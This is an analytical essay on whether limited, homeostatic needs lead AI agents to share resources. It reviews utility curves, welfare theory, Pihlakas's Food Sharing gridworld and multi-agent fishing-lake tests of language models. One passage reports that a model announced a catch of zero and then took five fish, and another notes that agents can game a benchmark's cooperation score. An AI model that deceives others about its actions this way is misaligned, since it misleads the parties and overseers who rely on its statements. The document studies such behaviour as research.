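A selfish agent with logarithmic utility still takes every free unit it can. If agent A has 9 units, agent B has 1, and a free unit lies between them, A takes it for a gain of 0.105, even though B would gain 0.693.

The same objection applies to Vallstrom's larger conclusion that advanced societies and AIs may have no incentive to colonize entire galaxies. If utility grows logarithmically with resources, another galaxy always adds a little utility, so the conclusion holds only when the downsides of reaching that galaxy outweigh the gain.

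A selfish agent has even less reason to give up food it already has. The transfer from A to B raises the sum of their utilities but lowers A's own. A gives up the unit only if its objective puts enough weight on B's utility, or if it expects something in return. The table shows the weight needed for A to give up each unit.

| Unit moved from A to B | Logarithmic: A's loss and B's gain | Weight needed | Set point of 10: A's loss and B's gain | Weight needed |
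|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.118 and 0.693 | 0.17 | 3 and 17 | 0.18 |
| Second | 0.134 and 0.405 | 0.33 | 5 and 15 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.154 and 0.288 | 0.54 | 7 and 13 | 0.54 |
| Fourth | 0.182 and 0.223 | 0.82 | 9 and 11 | 0.82 |

A linear agent would need a weight of 1 for every unit, so both curves make giving easier. But in this example a set point makes it no easier than a logarithm does. The two kinds of agent behave almost identically until A has more than its set point. If A has 12 units and a set point of 10, it gains 3 in utility by getting rid of one unit, while a logarithmic agent with 12 units loses 0.087.

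The weights also determine how likely a return must be for A to benefit from giving. If A gives B a unit now, and B may give one back when their positions are reversed, a 17% chance of return is enough. Reciprocity can therefore benefit A even when a return is unlikely, as it does among foragers.

Sharing also depends on how quickly the utility curve flattens. Vallstrom points out that economists call returns diminishing even if they decrease only very slightly, as with u = x − e^(−x), which is almost a straight line once x is more than a few units. With that curve, A would need a weight of 0.81 on B's utility to give away its first unit, compared with 0.17 for the logarithm. Vallstrom therefore reserves the word "diminishing" for curves, such as the logarithm, that eventually grow more slowly than every root of x (the square root, the tenth root and so on). This definition excludes the square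 root itself.

### Comparing one agent's gain with another's

We can conclude from B's gain of 0.693 and A's loss of 0.118 that the transfer does more good than harm only if the two numbers are on the same scale. Multiplying A's utility by ten leaves A's selfish choices unchanged, but A then loses 1.18 from the transfer, so the sum of utilities falls.

Economists had argued that a pound means less to the rich than to the poor, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, objected in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that no observation can show that one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. A person's purchases show only how that person ranks their own options.

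Marshall thought a given sum was worth more to a poorer person than to a richer one, but he also wrote that economists cannot directly compare two people's desires. They can compare only measures of those desires, such as the prices each person would pay.

Roy Harrod replied in 1938 that economists who strictly followed Robbins's objection to comparing different people's utility could recommend hardly anything, since almost every policy hurts someone. Robbins agreed that people should count equally, but insisted that this was an ethical assumption, not a scientific finding. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that people make such comparisons all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's place.

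In *The Economics of Control* (1944), Abba Lerner argued that a planner who cannot tell who gets more utility from money should divide it equally. Suppose one of two agents has its logarithmic utility multiplied by ten, but the planner doesn't know which. Dividing 10 units equally gives a total utility of 17.7 in either case. Giving one agent 9 units and the other 1 yields 22.0 if the planner favors the right agent and 2.2 if not, or 12.1 on average. Lerner's argument still assumes that the planner wants the largest total and can add the two utilities together, so it avoids only part of Robbins's objection.

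The problem is easier in one respect with artificial agents, because a designer can choose a common scale, as Yoshida and Man did when they added half of one agent's drive to another's. This choice determines how the agents treat each other, but it does not show that a shortage matters equally to both. For people, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) uses the probability that a person can reach a given goal, which avoids comparing satisfaction. A probability always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can become a utility monster by having more intense desires. The drawback is that a goal somebody badly wants counts for no more than one they barely care about.

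### Money and other resources with many uses

A person may want no more than 30 pounds of tea but still want more money. Marshall wrote that there is "a limit to each separate want" but that the variety of wants is endless. Money can serve all of them, so it stays useful long after any one want is met.

Suppose an agent has a single want, with a set point of 10, and each unit costs one coin. The first coin is worth 19 to it and the tenth is worth 1, after which it has no use for money. If it has ten such wants, it follows Gossen's second rule by spending the first coin on one want, the second on another, and so on. Each of its first ten coins is then worth 19, each of the next ten is worth 17, and it needs 100 coins before it is satisfied. Within each group of ten, it values every coin equally, as a linear agent would.

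An agent with more wants needs more money, and the value it gets from each extra dollar falls more slowly. If it keeps acquiring new wants, it may never have enough. The same is true of electricity, computing power and other resources that serve many purposes, which are the ones AI agents are most likely to compete for. If the list of wants is short and fixed, a set point for each want still caps how much the agent needs in total.

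An extra pound is worth less to people as they get richer. In Marshall's example, a clerk who earns £100 a year will walk to work in heavier rain than one who earns £300, because the fare means more to him. But both would still take free money, so its declining value gives them no reason to leave it for others.

The desire for money may also depend on fear of future shortages or on what other people have, and either can keep the utility curve from flattening.

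### When the last unit matters most

Some resources are worth little until an agent has enough of them. Suppose A and B each have a machine that needs 8 units of fuel to start. If A has 9 units and B has 1, A can run its machine. If they divide the fuel equally, each has 5 and neither machine can start. Marginal utility rises at the eighth unit, because the first seven are useless without it, and falls only after that.

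This can reverse the argument for pooling. If each agent is lucky half the time and keeps its own fuel, each runs its machine half the time. If they promise to split the fuel equally, neither ever runs its machine. But if the machine needs only 5 units, the same promise lets both agents run their machines all the time. The agents in the first case would do better to take turns using the pooled fuel, but that takes more coordination than dividing it.

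Complements cause a similar problem. Marshall gives the example of raw cotton and the labour of cotton spinners, where the demand for one depends on the supply of the other. An agent with ten left shoes and no right ones gains nothing from another left shoe, but a single right shoe gives it a pair. If its neighbour has ten right shoes, exchanging five for five gives each of them five pairs. If the agent instead gives away five left shoes, the neighbour has five pairs and the agent still has none, with fewer shoes left to trade.

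So whether an equal division helps depends on the size of the units the agents need. The utility of food roughly follows the smooth curves in the examples once an agent has enough to survive. The utility of spare parts, licences and computer chips often doesn't, because a job may need a minimum number of them at once.

### Markets with satiated buyers

Economists' best-known argument for markets is the first welfare theorem. Suppose everyone trades at the same prices, and the amounts people want to buy match the amounts for sale. By the theorem, no rearrangement could then make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem assumes local non-satiation, which means that some small change would make people better off, whatever they have.

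The proof needs that assumption because people who can always be a little better off spend everything they have. Anything they liked just as much would cost at least as much as what they bought, and anything they liked more would cost more. A rearrangement that helped someone and hurt nobody would therefore cost more than all the goods in the market are worth, which is impossible. But a satiated buyer might be just as happy with something cheaper, so the proof fails.

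Suppose food is the only good. A has 12 units and is content with anything from 8 to 12, while B has 2 and wants 10. At any positive price, A is willing to keep its 12 units and B can afford only its own 2, so the market clears. Yet moving 4 units from A to B would help B without making A worse off.

When each agent has a single set point, there may be no price at which the market clears. Suppose A has 14 units of food, B has 2, and both want exactly 10. At any positive price, A keeps 10 and B can afford only the 2 it already has, so 4 units go unsold. If food is free, they want 20 units between them, but there are only 16.

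Economists have solved this problem by giving buyers something extra to spend. Jacques Drèze and Heinz Müller (1980), in *Optimality Properties of Rationing Schemes*, studied markets with fixed prices and added coupons as a second currency. Andreu Mas-Colell (1992), in *Equilibrium Theory with Possibly Satiated Preferences*, let people spend somewhat more than their own goods are worth. Suppose food in the example costs one coin per unit and each agent gets an allowance of 4 coins. A has no use for the allowance, but B can now buy 4 more units. A ends up with 10 units and B with 6, and no food is wasted.

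Two neighbours would hardly need such a scheme. With a set point of 10, A is better off without its last 4 units, so it would let B have them. The difficulty arises when many agents interact only through prices, because a satiated seller has no reason to want payment.

The difficulty goes away if A also has an open-ended goal, such as wanting gold coins without limit. A is then never fully satiated, so the theorem's assumption holds, and A will sell its spare food to B for gold. But B can eat only if it has gold, and an outcome in which B goes hungry may still satisfy the theorem. If designers give agents finite goals so that they leave resources for others, ordinary prices can't be relied on to distribute what is left.

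### A selfish agent and a planner

Much of the appeal of diminishing returns as an argument for sharing comes from the case of a planner that cares about several people and applies a concave utility curve to each person's share. If A has 9 units of food and B has 1, a selfish A with logarithmic utility keeps all 9. A planner that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of their shares moves 4 units from A to B, leaving each with 5. The planner has a reason to divide the food equally because it counts B's utility as well as A's.

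Heitzig and Potham design an objective of this kind for a robot meant to give people more power over their lives. They require the objective to follow the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving something from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement as long as it does not simply swap their positions. In a simple case, where each person can reliably reach a certain number of goals, the robot's penalty for each person is 1 divided by that number. If one person can reach nine goals and another can reach one, the penalties add up to 1.11. The total falls to 0.63 with eight and two, and to 0.40 with five each. A robot with this objective would try to equalize the number of goals they can reach, even if neither person cared about the other.

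Researchers sometimes offer the same mathematics for both uses, which makes the two easy to confuse. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas transform each objective with a concave curve and add the results. They say the objectives can stand for different moral systems or for different people's preferences, and that balancing people's preferences is a form of fairness. One of their curves is ln(1 + x) for gains and 1 − e^(−x) for losses. If two people each gain 1, their total score is 1.39. If one gains 4 and the other loses 2, the total score is −4.78, although the untransformed gains and losses add up to 2 in both cases.

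The experiments used a single agent with one reward for doing its task and another for avoiding side effects, such as leaving a door open or breaking a bottle. The agent learned faster with the concave curve than with an earlier method that used thresholds. The result supports concave curves as a way for one agent to balance two goals, but the tests had no second person to treat fairly.

Yoshida and Man's coupled agents share more than the selfish agent and less than the planner. In the example where one agent has 9 units and the other has 1, an agent that gives its partner's utility a weight of 0.5 would hand over 2 units and keep 7, whether its own utility curve is logarithmic or has a set point of 10. A planner that weighs both agents equally would give each 5 units, but it needs the authority to take food from an agent that would rather keep it.

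## The Food Sharing benchmark and its results

In Food Sharing, a test environment by Pihlakas, two agents have to manage a single food tile without a planner that has authority over both and can divide the food equally. It is the only one of his eight main environments in which two agents need the same thing. In *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, Pihlakas writes that he expects homeostatic goals to help AI systems share resources. The Food Sharing results are weak evidence for this, partly because most of the agents did badly and partly because of how the environment scores them.

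### Eight environments in three stages

The environments are gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one tile at a time. Each map is seven tiles by seven, but the outer ring is wall, so the playable area is five by five. Pihlakas built the environments by extending the software behind *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of tests from Google's AI lab DeepMind.

The DeepMind tests separate the reward, which an agent observes and tries to collect, from a performance function, which it never observes. The performance function also accounts for safety, so an agent that reaches its goal safely scores higher than one that reaches it dangerously. An agent that does nothing is safe but may score lower than either.

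Pihlakas goes further and keeps a separate score for each objective.

| Stage | Environment | Adds to the score | Subtracts from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Danger Tiles | Food | Injury |
| 1 | Predators | Food | Injury |
| 1 | Food Homeostasis | Food | Too little or too much food |
| 1 | Food Sustainability | Food | Nothing |
| 2 | Food-Drink Homeostasis | Food, drink | Too little or too much of either |
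| 2 | Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold | Food, drink, gold | Too little or too much food or drink |
| 2 | Food-Drink Homeostasis, Gold-Silver | Food, drink, gold, silver | Too little or too much food or drink |
| 3 | Food Sharing | Food, cooperation | Too little food, movement |

The first stage covers basic needs and dangers, the second covers balancing several objectives, and the third covers cooperation. A supplementary environment, Food Unbounded, tests only whether an agent can find food and eat it.

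Separate scores show failures that a total can hide, such as an agent collecting plenty of gold while going thirsty. With two agents, the tester also needs each agent's scores, because an average can hide one agent's hunger.

### Two agents and one tile

The food tile in Food Sharing neither runs out nor grows, and only one agent can eat at each step. An agent gains points for eating and cooperation points for letting the other agent eat. It loses points when it is short of food and when it moves. An agent gets cooperation points only at steps when the other agent eats, so it earns nothing by leaving the tile empty.

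Four of the other environments penalize overeating, but Food Sharing does not. Meals still add to an agent's food score after it is no longer hungry. An agent that followed these scores would be a maximizer that could go hungry but never be satiated. If it left the tile, it would do so because cooperation earned points, not because it had eaten enough.

Every agent in Food Sharing has a reason to share from the start, whereas an agent in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task had one only when the experimenters coupled the two drives.

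The cooperation score also doesn't distinguish a generous agent from one that is shut out. If agent A sits on the tile and eats for the whole episode while agent B never gets a chance to eat, B earns cooperation points at every step and A earns none.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the total. An agent gains 20 points per step for eating and 30 for letting the other agent eat, and it loses 60 for being hungry. The example ignores movement.

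| What the agents do | A's average per step | B's average per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always eats and B is always hungry | 20 | 30 − 60 = −30 | −10 |
| They take turns and neither goes hungry | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Without the hunger penalty, both rows would total 50, because at every step one agent earns 20 for eating and the other earns 30 for not eating. Taking turns earns the pair more only because it prevents hunger. Food Sharing therefore tests whether two agents can coordinate well enough to keep both fed. This is worth testing because agents with limited needs can fail at it too, but it does not test whether satiation leads to sharing.

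### What an agent earns by stepping aside

Whether a selfish agent gains by stepping aside depends on how the scores are weighted, and the November 2025 version of Pihlakas's paper does not list the weights. If, for example, eating earned 20 points and cooperation 10, a well-fed agent would score highest by staying on the tile. If cooperation earned 30 instead, the agent would score highest by letting its neighbour eat and returning just before it got hungry, so it could look considerate while acting only to raise its own score.

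The published averages allow a rough estimate of the weights. In Food Unbounded, where only food counts, a program with handwritten rules averaged 19.9 points per step in the 2024 version of the paper. An agent would average this over a 400-step episode if eating earned 20 points per step and reaching the food took two steps. An agent that moved at random averaged 0.76, which also fits a weight of about 20. It would spend about 4% of its time on each of the 25 tiles, and so earn 0.8 points per step if one tile had food.

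If eating also earns 20 points in Food Sharing, the two agents together can earn at most 20 points per step from food. The handwritten rules averaged 48.5 when the layout stayed the same. Hunger and movement only subtract points, so at least 28.5 would have come from cooperation. If 48.5 is an average over the two agents rather than their total, cooperation contributed even more.

On this estimate, an agent earns more when its neighbour eats than when it does. Even an agent that cared only about its own score, and could never have enough food, should give way whenever it was not hungry. Good results in Food Sharing would then be as compatible with maximizers that had learned what earns the most points as with Pihlakas's hypothesis.

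### How the agents did

Pihlakas tested three standard reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and A2C (advantage actor-critic) adjust the agent's policy directly. For comparison, he used the random agent as a rough lower limit and the handwritten rules as a rough upper limit. He also tried GPT-4o mini, which had no training on the task.

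| Agent | Layout | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | Changing | −87 |
| DQN | Changing | −82 to −87 |
| PPO and A2C | Changing | About −89 to −90 |
| GPT-4o mini, one trial | Changing | 11.4 |
| Handwritten rules | Changing | 41.5 |
| PPO, both agents sharing weights | Fixed | −43.9 |
| Best DQN | Fixed | −5.5 |
| Best PPO, separate networks | Fixed | −3.6 |
| Handwritten rules | Fixed | 48.5 |

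With changing layouts, the trained agents did about as well as agents that moved at random. Most of the points they lost were probably for hunger, since agents that rarely reach the tile earn little for food or cooperation. An agent that cannot find the food can neither share it nor keep it to itself, so these scores provide almost no evidence about cooperation.

The trained agents did much better with a fixed layout, where they could memorize the route to the tile. Their training was long enough to teach them something about a map that never changed, but what they learned did not carry over to new maps. Longer training on more varied maps might have helped. The handwritten rules lost only 7 points when the layout changed, so the changing maps were not much harder for a program that already had a working strategy.

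Even with a fixed layout, the best trained agents scored about 50 points lower than the handwritten rules. They had presumably found the food, so some of this gap may reflect trouble taking turns. It could also come from wasted movement or slow learning.

In one of the two PPO setups, the agents share weights, so whatever one learns, the other learns too. In the other, they have separate networks and can develop different habits. The separate networks scored about 40 points more, which suggests that different habits help when only one agent can use the tile.

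Those habits may not be fair. One agent might have learned to eat while the other learned to stay out of the way, collecting cooperation points but going hungry. With the invented weights above, that arrangement totals −10, close to the −3.6 of the best PPO agents, though different weights would give a different total. Clumsy turn-taking could produce the same score, but each agent's hunger score would show which had happened.

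GPT-4o mini scored 11.4, about three-quarters of the way from the random agent's score to that of the handwritten rules. This is a good result for a small model with no practice, especially since it barely beat the random agent in the environment with gold and silver. It supports the view that the trained agents failed mainly because they could not cope with new maps, rather than because the task is too hard.

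But a single trial cannot show how often the model would do this well, and the score is now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4o mini dates from 2024. Biological and Economical Alignment Benchmarks, the research collective that maintains the code, was still updating it in April 2026, but the November 2025 paper includes no newer language model. Current models might do much better, though for the reasons above, a high score would not show that they shared because they had enough.

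The handwritten rules may be the closest thing in the benchmark to a satiable agent. According to the 2024 version of Pihlakas's paper, the rules use the same code in every environment and follow the objectives of food consumption and food homeostasis. If that code makes a full agent leave the tile, the scores of 41.5 and 48.5 are an encouraging example of limited needs freeing a resource for another agent. Measuring how much the limit contributed would require running the same rules without it, but Pihlakas does not compare homeostatic agents with maximizers in Food Sharing, whether handwritten or trained.

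### A test that the random agent wins

Food Sustainability tests whether an agent can avoid destroying its own food supply. It has one agent, which is scored only for food. Food regrows slowly when little is left, and no new food can appear elsewhere on the map while the agent is eating.

The random agent averaged 9.04 in this environment, while the handwritten rules averaged 0.64. The 2024 version of the paper showed the same reversal, with scores of 8.6 and 0.95. Pihlakas explains that the food spreads across the map while the random agent is still finding it. The agent that follows the handwritten rules goes for the food immediately because its code does not account enough for sustainability.

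If a step of eating is worth 20 points here too, the random agent ate on about 181 of its 400 steps (45%) and the handwritten agent on about 13 (3%). The handwritten agent ended up with far less food because it was much better at finding it.

The random agent gave the food time to grow because it was slow, not because it held back, so an agent that learned to eat faster could easily score lower. This makes the scores hard to interpret, because a trained agent might get 9 by managing the food well or by learning almost nothing. The handwritten rules don't work as an upper limit here either. A better one would be a program that waited for the food to spread and then ate no faster than it grew back.

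If agents following the handwritten rules do stop eating when they are full, then a set point that limited how much each agent needed still failed to protect the supply, as also happened with three agents at the fishing ground.

Success in this environment also would not show that agents can look after a common-pool resource, because no rival is present to eat the food that one agent leaves to grow. Melting Pot, a DeepMind suite of multi-agent tests that Pihlakas cites, does include shared supplies that agents can exhaust.

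### Simple maps and ambiguous failures

A reader of Pihlakas's post *Building AI safety benchmark environments* was not excited by gridworlds. The designer of a gridworld represents food or gold directly as a symbol and leaves out the lower-level detail that lets people and machines learn what to value in the real world.

Pihlakas agreed that tests need enough complexity, and said he began making benchmarks because other AI safety tests left out important objectives. But he gave two reasons for starting with simple benchmarks. If an agent fails in a complicated environment, it may be unclear whether it has the wrong objectives or just cannot understand what it sees. Complicated simulations also take longer to run, which excludes researchers who cannot afford them.

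The first reason is sound, but the results with changing layouts show that a five-by-five grid has the same problem. The trained agents could not reliably reach the food, so nobody can tell from their scores what they would have done with it. Pihlakas and his collaborators later removed the map in BioBlue, and language models still often drifted away from bounded targets. Removing the map from Food Sharing would be harder, because competing for a place is part of the task.

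The reader accepted that a test need not be as complex as the world, but worried that agents could more easily game a small benchmark on questions where people's values are inconsistent or conflict. The cooperation score in Food Sharing has a similar weakness, even though its intended meaning is fairly clear. An agent can earn cooperation points while ignoring its neighbour's needs, as long as the neighbour eats.

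Two of Pihlakas's ideas for richer gridworlds would make Food Sharing more informative. He suggests adding a layer to the agents' observations that could show facial expressions or other signs of an agent's state. An agent could then notice when the other was hungrier and give way. He also suggests letting agents send each other text messages. They could then agree to take turns, and a tester could check whether they kept the agreement when one of them would gain by breaking it.

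### Environments still to come

Pihlakas is planning at least 12 more experiments and has already implemented some of them. One proposed environment has two or more types of shared resource. Each agent needs every type, but only one agent can use a resource at a time. Unlike Food Sharing, this environment could test whether an agent with enough of one resource makes room for its neighbour by turning to another.

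Another would place agents with different objectives in a warehouse or factory with little space and few tools. Pihlakas wants to see whether they tolerate changes that others make to their surroundings. For example, an agent might find that another had taken a tool it needed, and would have to wait or work around the problem. He calls this tolerance "interruptibility", a word other researchers usually use for whether people can stop or pause an agent.

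A third idea is to give one agent more power than another and see whether it takes a better reward at the other's expense. This would help distinguish an agent that yields to its neighbours from one that leaves food simply because it is full, since the latter would treat weak and strong neighbours alike.

Pihlakas also plans to let an agent create two types of helper: a well-behaved one and a runaway optimizer, which pursues a single objective without limit. The agent would have to learn to tell them apart and create only the well-behaved type. This addresses the worry that a satiable agent might build a helper that never stops. At first the helpers would follow fixed programs, so the environment would test an agent's ability to recognize a bad helper but not to design a good one.

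Joel Pyykkö's related idea, "The dark sea", appears in *Descriptions of the new gridworlds experiments*, a set of project notes on environments that use an extended version of the same DeepMind framework. The map has no edges, and an agent can fortify its own patch against unknown attacks. The experiment would test whether an agent with a limited task finishes it or keeps expanding and improving its defences forever. It would let researchers run the paperclip fortress scenario, which has so far been only a thought experiment.

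As described, none of these environments compares satiable agents with maximizers on the same task. The single-agent environments in the project notes have a penalty for eating without a break, which the tester can switch on or off. A similar switch in Food Sharing would allow the comparison, as long as the agents got no reward for cooperation. The tester could still count how often each agent ate but hide the count from the agents, much as the DeepMind tests hide their performance function.

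Even then, the result could depend on whether an agent eats automatically whenever it stands on the tile. A penalty for overeating gives a full agent a reason to leave only if it cannot stay there without eating.

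## Tests of restraint over shared resources, and what a decisive test needs

Like Food Sharing, most tests of shared resources do not compare agents that can have enough with agents that cannot. Researchers have run many such tests since 2017, mostly to find out whether self-interested agents can keep a shared supply from running out, and they seldom gave the agents a limited need. The results are still useful because they show several other reasons an agent might hold back.

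### Apples that grow back

Perolat and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained agents to collect apples. Apples regrew faster where other apples remained nearby, and never regrew in a patch that the agents had stripped. Each apple earned a point, no matter how many the agent had already collected. Agents could also fire a beam that temporarily removed a rival from the map.

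Early in training, the agents were too clumsy to do much harm. Once they had learned to collect apples efficiently, they stripped the patches and everyone's harvest fell. Later they learned to use the beam to remove rivals for a while, which gave the apples time to regrow. On maps where an agent could guard a patch, some kept the others out and harvests became more unequal. The supply recovered because agents excluded one another, which agents with limited needs should not have to do.

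Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the reward. They borrowed a formula from economics in which an agent's utility is

own reward − α × (how far others are ahead of it) − β × (how far it is ahead of others)

with both gaps averaged over the other agents. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Envy helped in an apple-harvesting game, because envious agents punished those who took too much. Guilt helped in a game where apples grew only if some agents spent time cleaning a river.

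An agent with a large enough guilt term will stop picking apples when it is ahead of the others, which can look like satiation. But it has a reason to start again as soon as they catch up, so no finite number of apples would satisfy it.

Melting Pot (2021), a DeepMind suite, collects games of this kind and tests whether trained agents' learned behavior still works among unfamiliar agents. In its harvesting games, too, an apple is worth the same no matter how many the agent has eaten.

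### A homeostatic reward for sheep and wolves

A master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden comes closer to the missing comparison. Palak (2026), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem*, simulated sheep that eat grass and wolves that eat sheep, and trained them with two different rewards. One gave an agent a point for every step it stayed alive. The other, which Palak calls homeostatic, depended on its energy E and its water W:

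reward = f(E) + f(W), where f(x) = 1 − (1 − x/0.8)² up to x = 0.8, and f(x) = 1 beyond that

This is the squared penalty for a shortage, with no penalty for excess. Raising energy from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.31 to the reward at each step. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds 0.06, and raising it further adds nothing.

Palak trained five models with each reward and measured how long both species survived, up to 4,000 steps. The models with the homeostatic reward seemed to learn sooner. But the p-values were 0.083 and 0.376, depending on how Palak defined success, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

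Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about how satiable agents compare with maximizers, because neither reward produced a maximizer of food. An agent's body could hold only a limited amount of energy and water, so an agent rewarded for survival had no use for more grass once it was full. An agent with the homeostatic reward also had a reason to fill up past 0.8, because a fuller store takes longer to run down. The two rewards therefore encouraged similar eating. The survival of both species is also a poor measure of sharing, because it does not show whether well-fed wolves spared sheep or failed to catch them.

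### Language models on a shared lake

Most recent tests use language models, and many build on GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately chooses a catch, then the agents learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months. When the lake is full, the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without reducing the stock. Two other scenarios use the same arithmetic for a shared pasture and a river that factories pollute.

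According to the agents' prompt, every ton of fish earns $1,000 and each fisherman wants to optimize his income over many months, so no catch is large enough to fully satisfy an agent's goal.

The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 6.7%. Most of the other models exhausted the resource within the first month or two.

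Unlimited wants are a poor explanation for these failures, because a group that divides the whole lake in the first month gets 20 tons each, while a group that takes 50 tons a month gets 120 tons each over the year. Piatti and colleagues blame the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of their catches. They found that models that did well on separate questions about how much to take lasted much longer in GovSim. When they added a sentence telling agents how much each could take without shrinking the resource, survival increased by four months on average. When they removed the discussions, the better models overused the resource by 22% more.

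The agents' goals did make some difference. After three months, the researchers added a newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents and told it to maximize its own profit without caring about the others. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with more models. Groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents survived all 12 months and caught 119.4 of the possible 120 tons each. GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month, but with the added sentence about the sustainable catch they lasted the full year and caught all 120 tons each. Their goal was the same in both cases, so one fact about the lake was enough to make them fish sustainably.

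The GPT-4o agents also lasted 12 months, but each caught only 71.3 tons, or about 6 a month. The group could have safely taken about 20 more tons a month, and every agent was supposed to want more income. The agents may have been cautious or miscalculated, but an experimenter who counted only the leftover fish might have concluded that they had all the fish they wanted.

Conversation can also produce restraint. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it took too much at first, then cut its catch after the others objected, and the lake survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake survived in one run out of three. With three or more GPT-4o-mini agents, it never survived, because they took too much before the first discussion.

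Later tests change the rules, but the agents' goal is still to get as much as they can. For example, *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussions from GovSim and tells each agent to maximize its long-run harvest. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. A satiable agent with that right should leave most of a large pool alone, so this would be a good setting in which to add a limited need.

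In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents announce their catches before they fish. In one round with three agents and a safe limit of nine fish, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced a catch of zero and took five. It reasoned that this would maximize its payout while keeping the lake sustainable. It stopped at five because of what the lake could sustain and what it expected the others to take, not because five fish were enough for it.

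### When each agent needs seven fish

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used the same lake but gave each agent a need for seven units of fish a round. An agent that catches less makes up the difference from its savings, and if it has too little saved, it is permanently eliminated. Five agents need 35 units a round in total, well below the 50 that a full lake can supply. In two harder versions, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 32.5 or 28 units a round.

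Rehm ran each of eight models five times in every version. When the agents could talk but not make laws, they lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs with the full lake, 5% with the smaller lake and none with the smallest.

The seven units are a minimum for survival. They are not a set point, because the rules do not penalize an agent for catching more. With the full lake, three of the models treated this need in completely different ways:

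| Model | Runs without starvation | Rounds with a total catch above 50 | Average survivors after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 1.6 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 took far more than it needed and emptied the lake in fewer than three rounds on average. GPT-5.4 Mini behaved as a satiable agent should. Its published efficiency was 70% in all five runs, with no inequality between agents, which implies that each agent took seven units per round. Every round, the group left 15 units in the lake that it could have taken safely.

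Groups of Mistral Large 3 never took more than half of the lake, so the stock was back at 100 units at the start of every round. Most of the agents starved anyway, because they asked for less than they needed. Each of the three models had only five runs, so these patterns may not hold in more runs. But writing a need into the rules does not guarantee that an agent will meet it and then stop taking more.

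The GPT-5.4 Mini results also show that steady needs can exhaust a resource when they exceed the supply. In the version where the lake could eventually supply only 32.5 units a round, the model's groups kept catching about 35 and ran out after eight rounds in every run. In the harshest version, they ran out after seven. The three agents at the fishing ground failed in the same way.

Rehm mainly wanted to know whether agents could save themselves by writing laws and voting on them. With the full lake, lawmaking raised the survival rate from 52.5% to 75%, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. With the smallest lake, the survival rate with lawmaking was only 2.5%. Letting the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted raised this to 27.5%, and so did giving the group a reserve of 100 units that agents could distribute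 by law.

The outcomes differed greatly despite these identical rates. With the reserve, all five agents survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs, because they passed laws to share it. With longer reasoning, all 11 successful groups had expelled members to reduce the demand for fish. Rehm counts a run as successful if no one starved while still a member, so both outcomes qualify. An experiment on whether limited needs help agents share would have to record what happened to each agent.

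### Asking for a share

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes a simpler experiment in which the needs are explicit. Four language-model agents share 100 units of computing capacity for one round. Each has a task with a stated need, sees the needs of all four tasks, and submits one request. If the requests add up to more than 100, each agent gets a share in proportion to its request.

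In half of the episodes, the agents had to maximize the payoff of their own principal, the party they worked for. In the other half, they had to maximize everyone's total welfare. There were also five sets of rules: no cap on requests, a cap of 30 whose value the agents could not see, a visible cap of 30, a visible cap with an instruction to ask only for what the task needed, and congestion pricing, which generally means charging more when demand is high.

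For GPT-4.1 Mini with the total-welfare objective, the results were as follows. The overclaim ratio measures how far requests exceeded true needs.

| Rules | Overclaim ratio | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0.639 | 0.825 |
| Hidden cap | 0.022 | 0.958 |
| Visible cap | 0.071 | 0.903 |
| Visible cap and need norm | 0 | 0.930 |
| Congestion pricing | 0.036 | 0.968 |

When the same model had to look after only its own principal and had no cap, it did not overclaim, and efficiency was 0.997. As Pihlakas's argument predicts, these selfish agents with limited needs asked only for what they needed.

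The agents that were supposed to care about everyone did worse because some of them thought the objective justified asking for enough to meet the whole group's needs. Suppose four agents need 10, 20, 30 and 40 units, and 100 units are available. Everyone gets enough if each agent asks for what it needs, but if each asks for 100 on behalf of the group, they get 25 each. The first two agents then have 20 units they cannot use between them, while the other two are 20 units short. A coupled agent could make the same mistake if it gathered food for a partner without knowing what others were already gathering.

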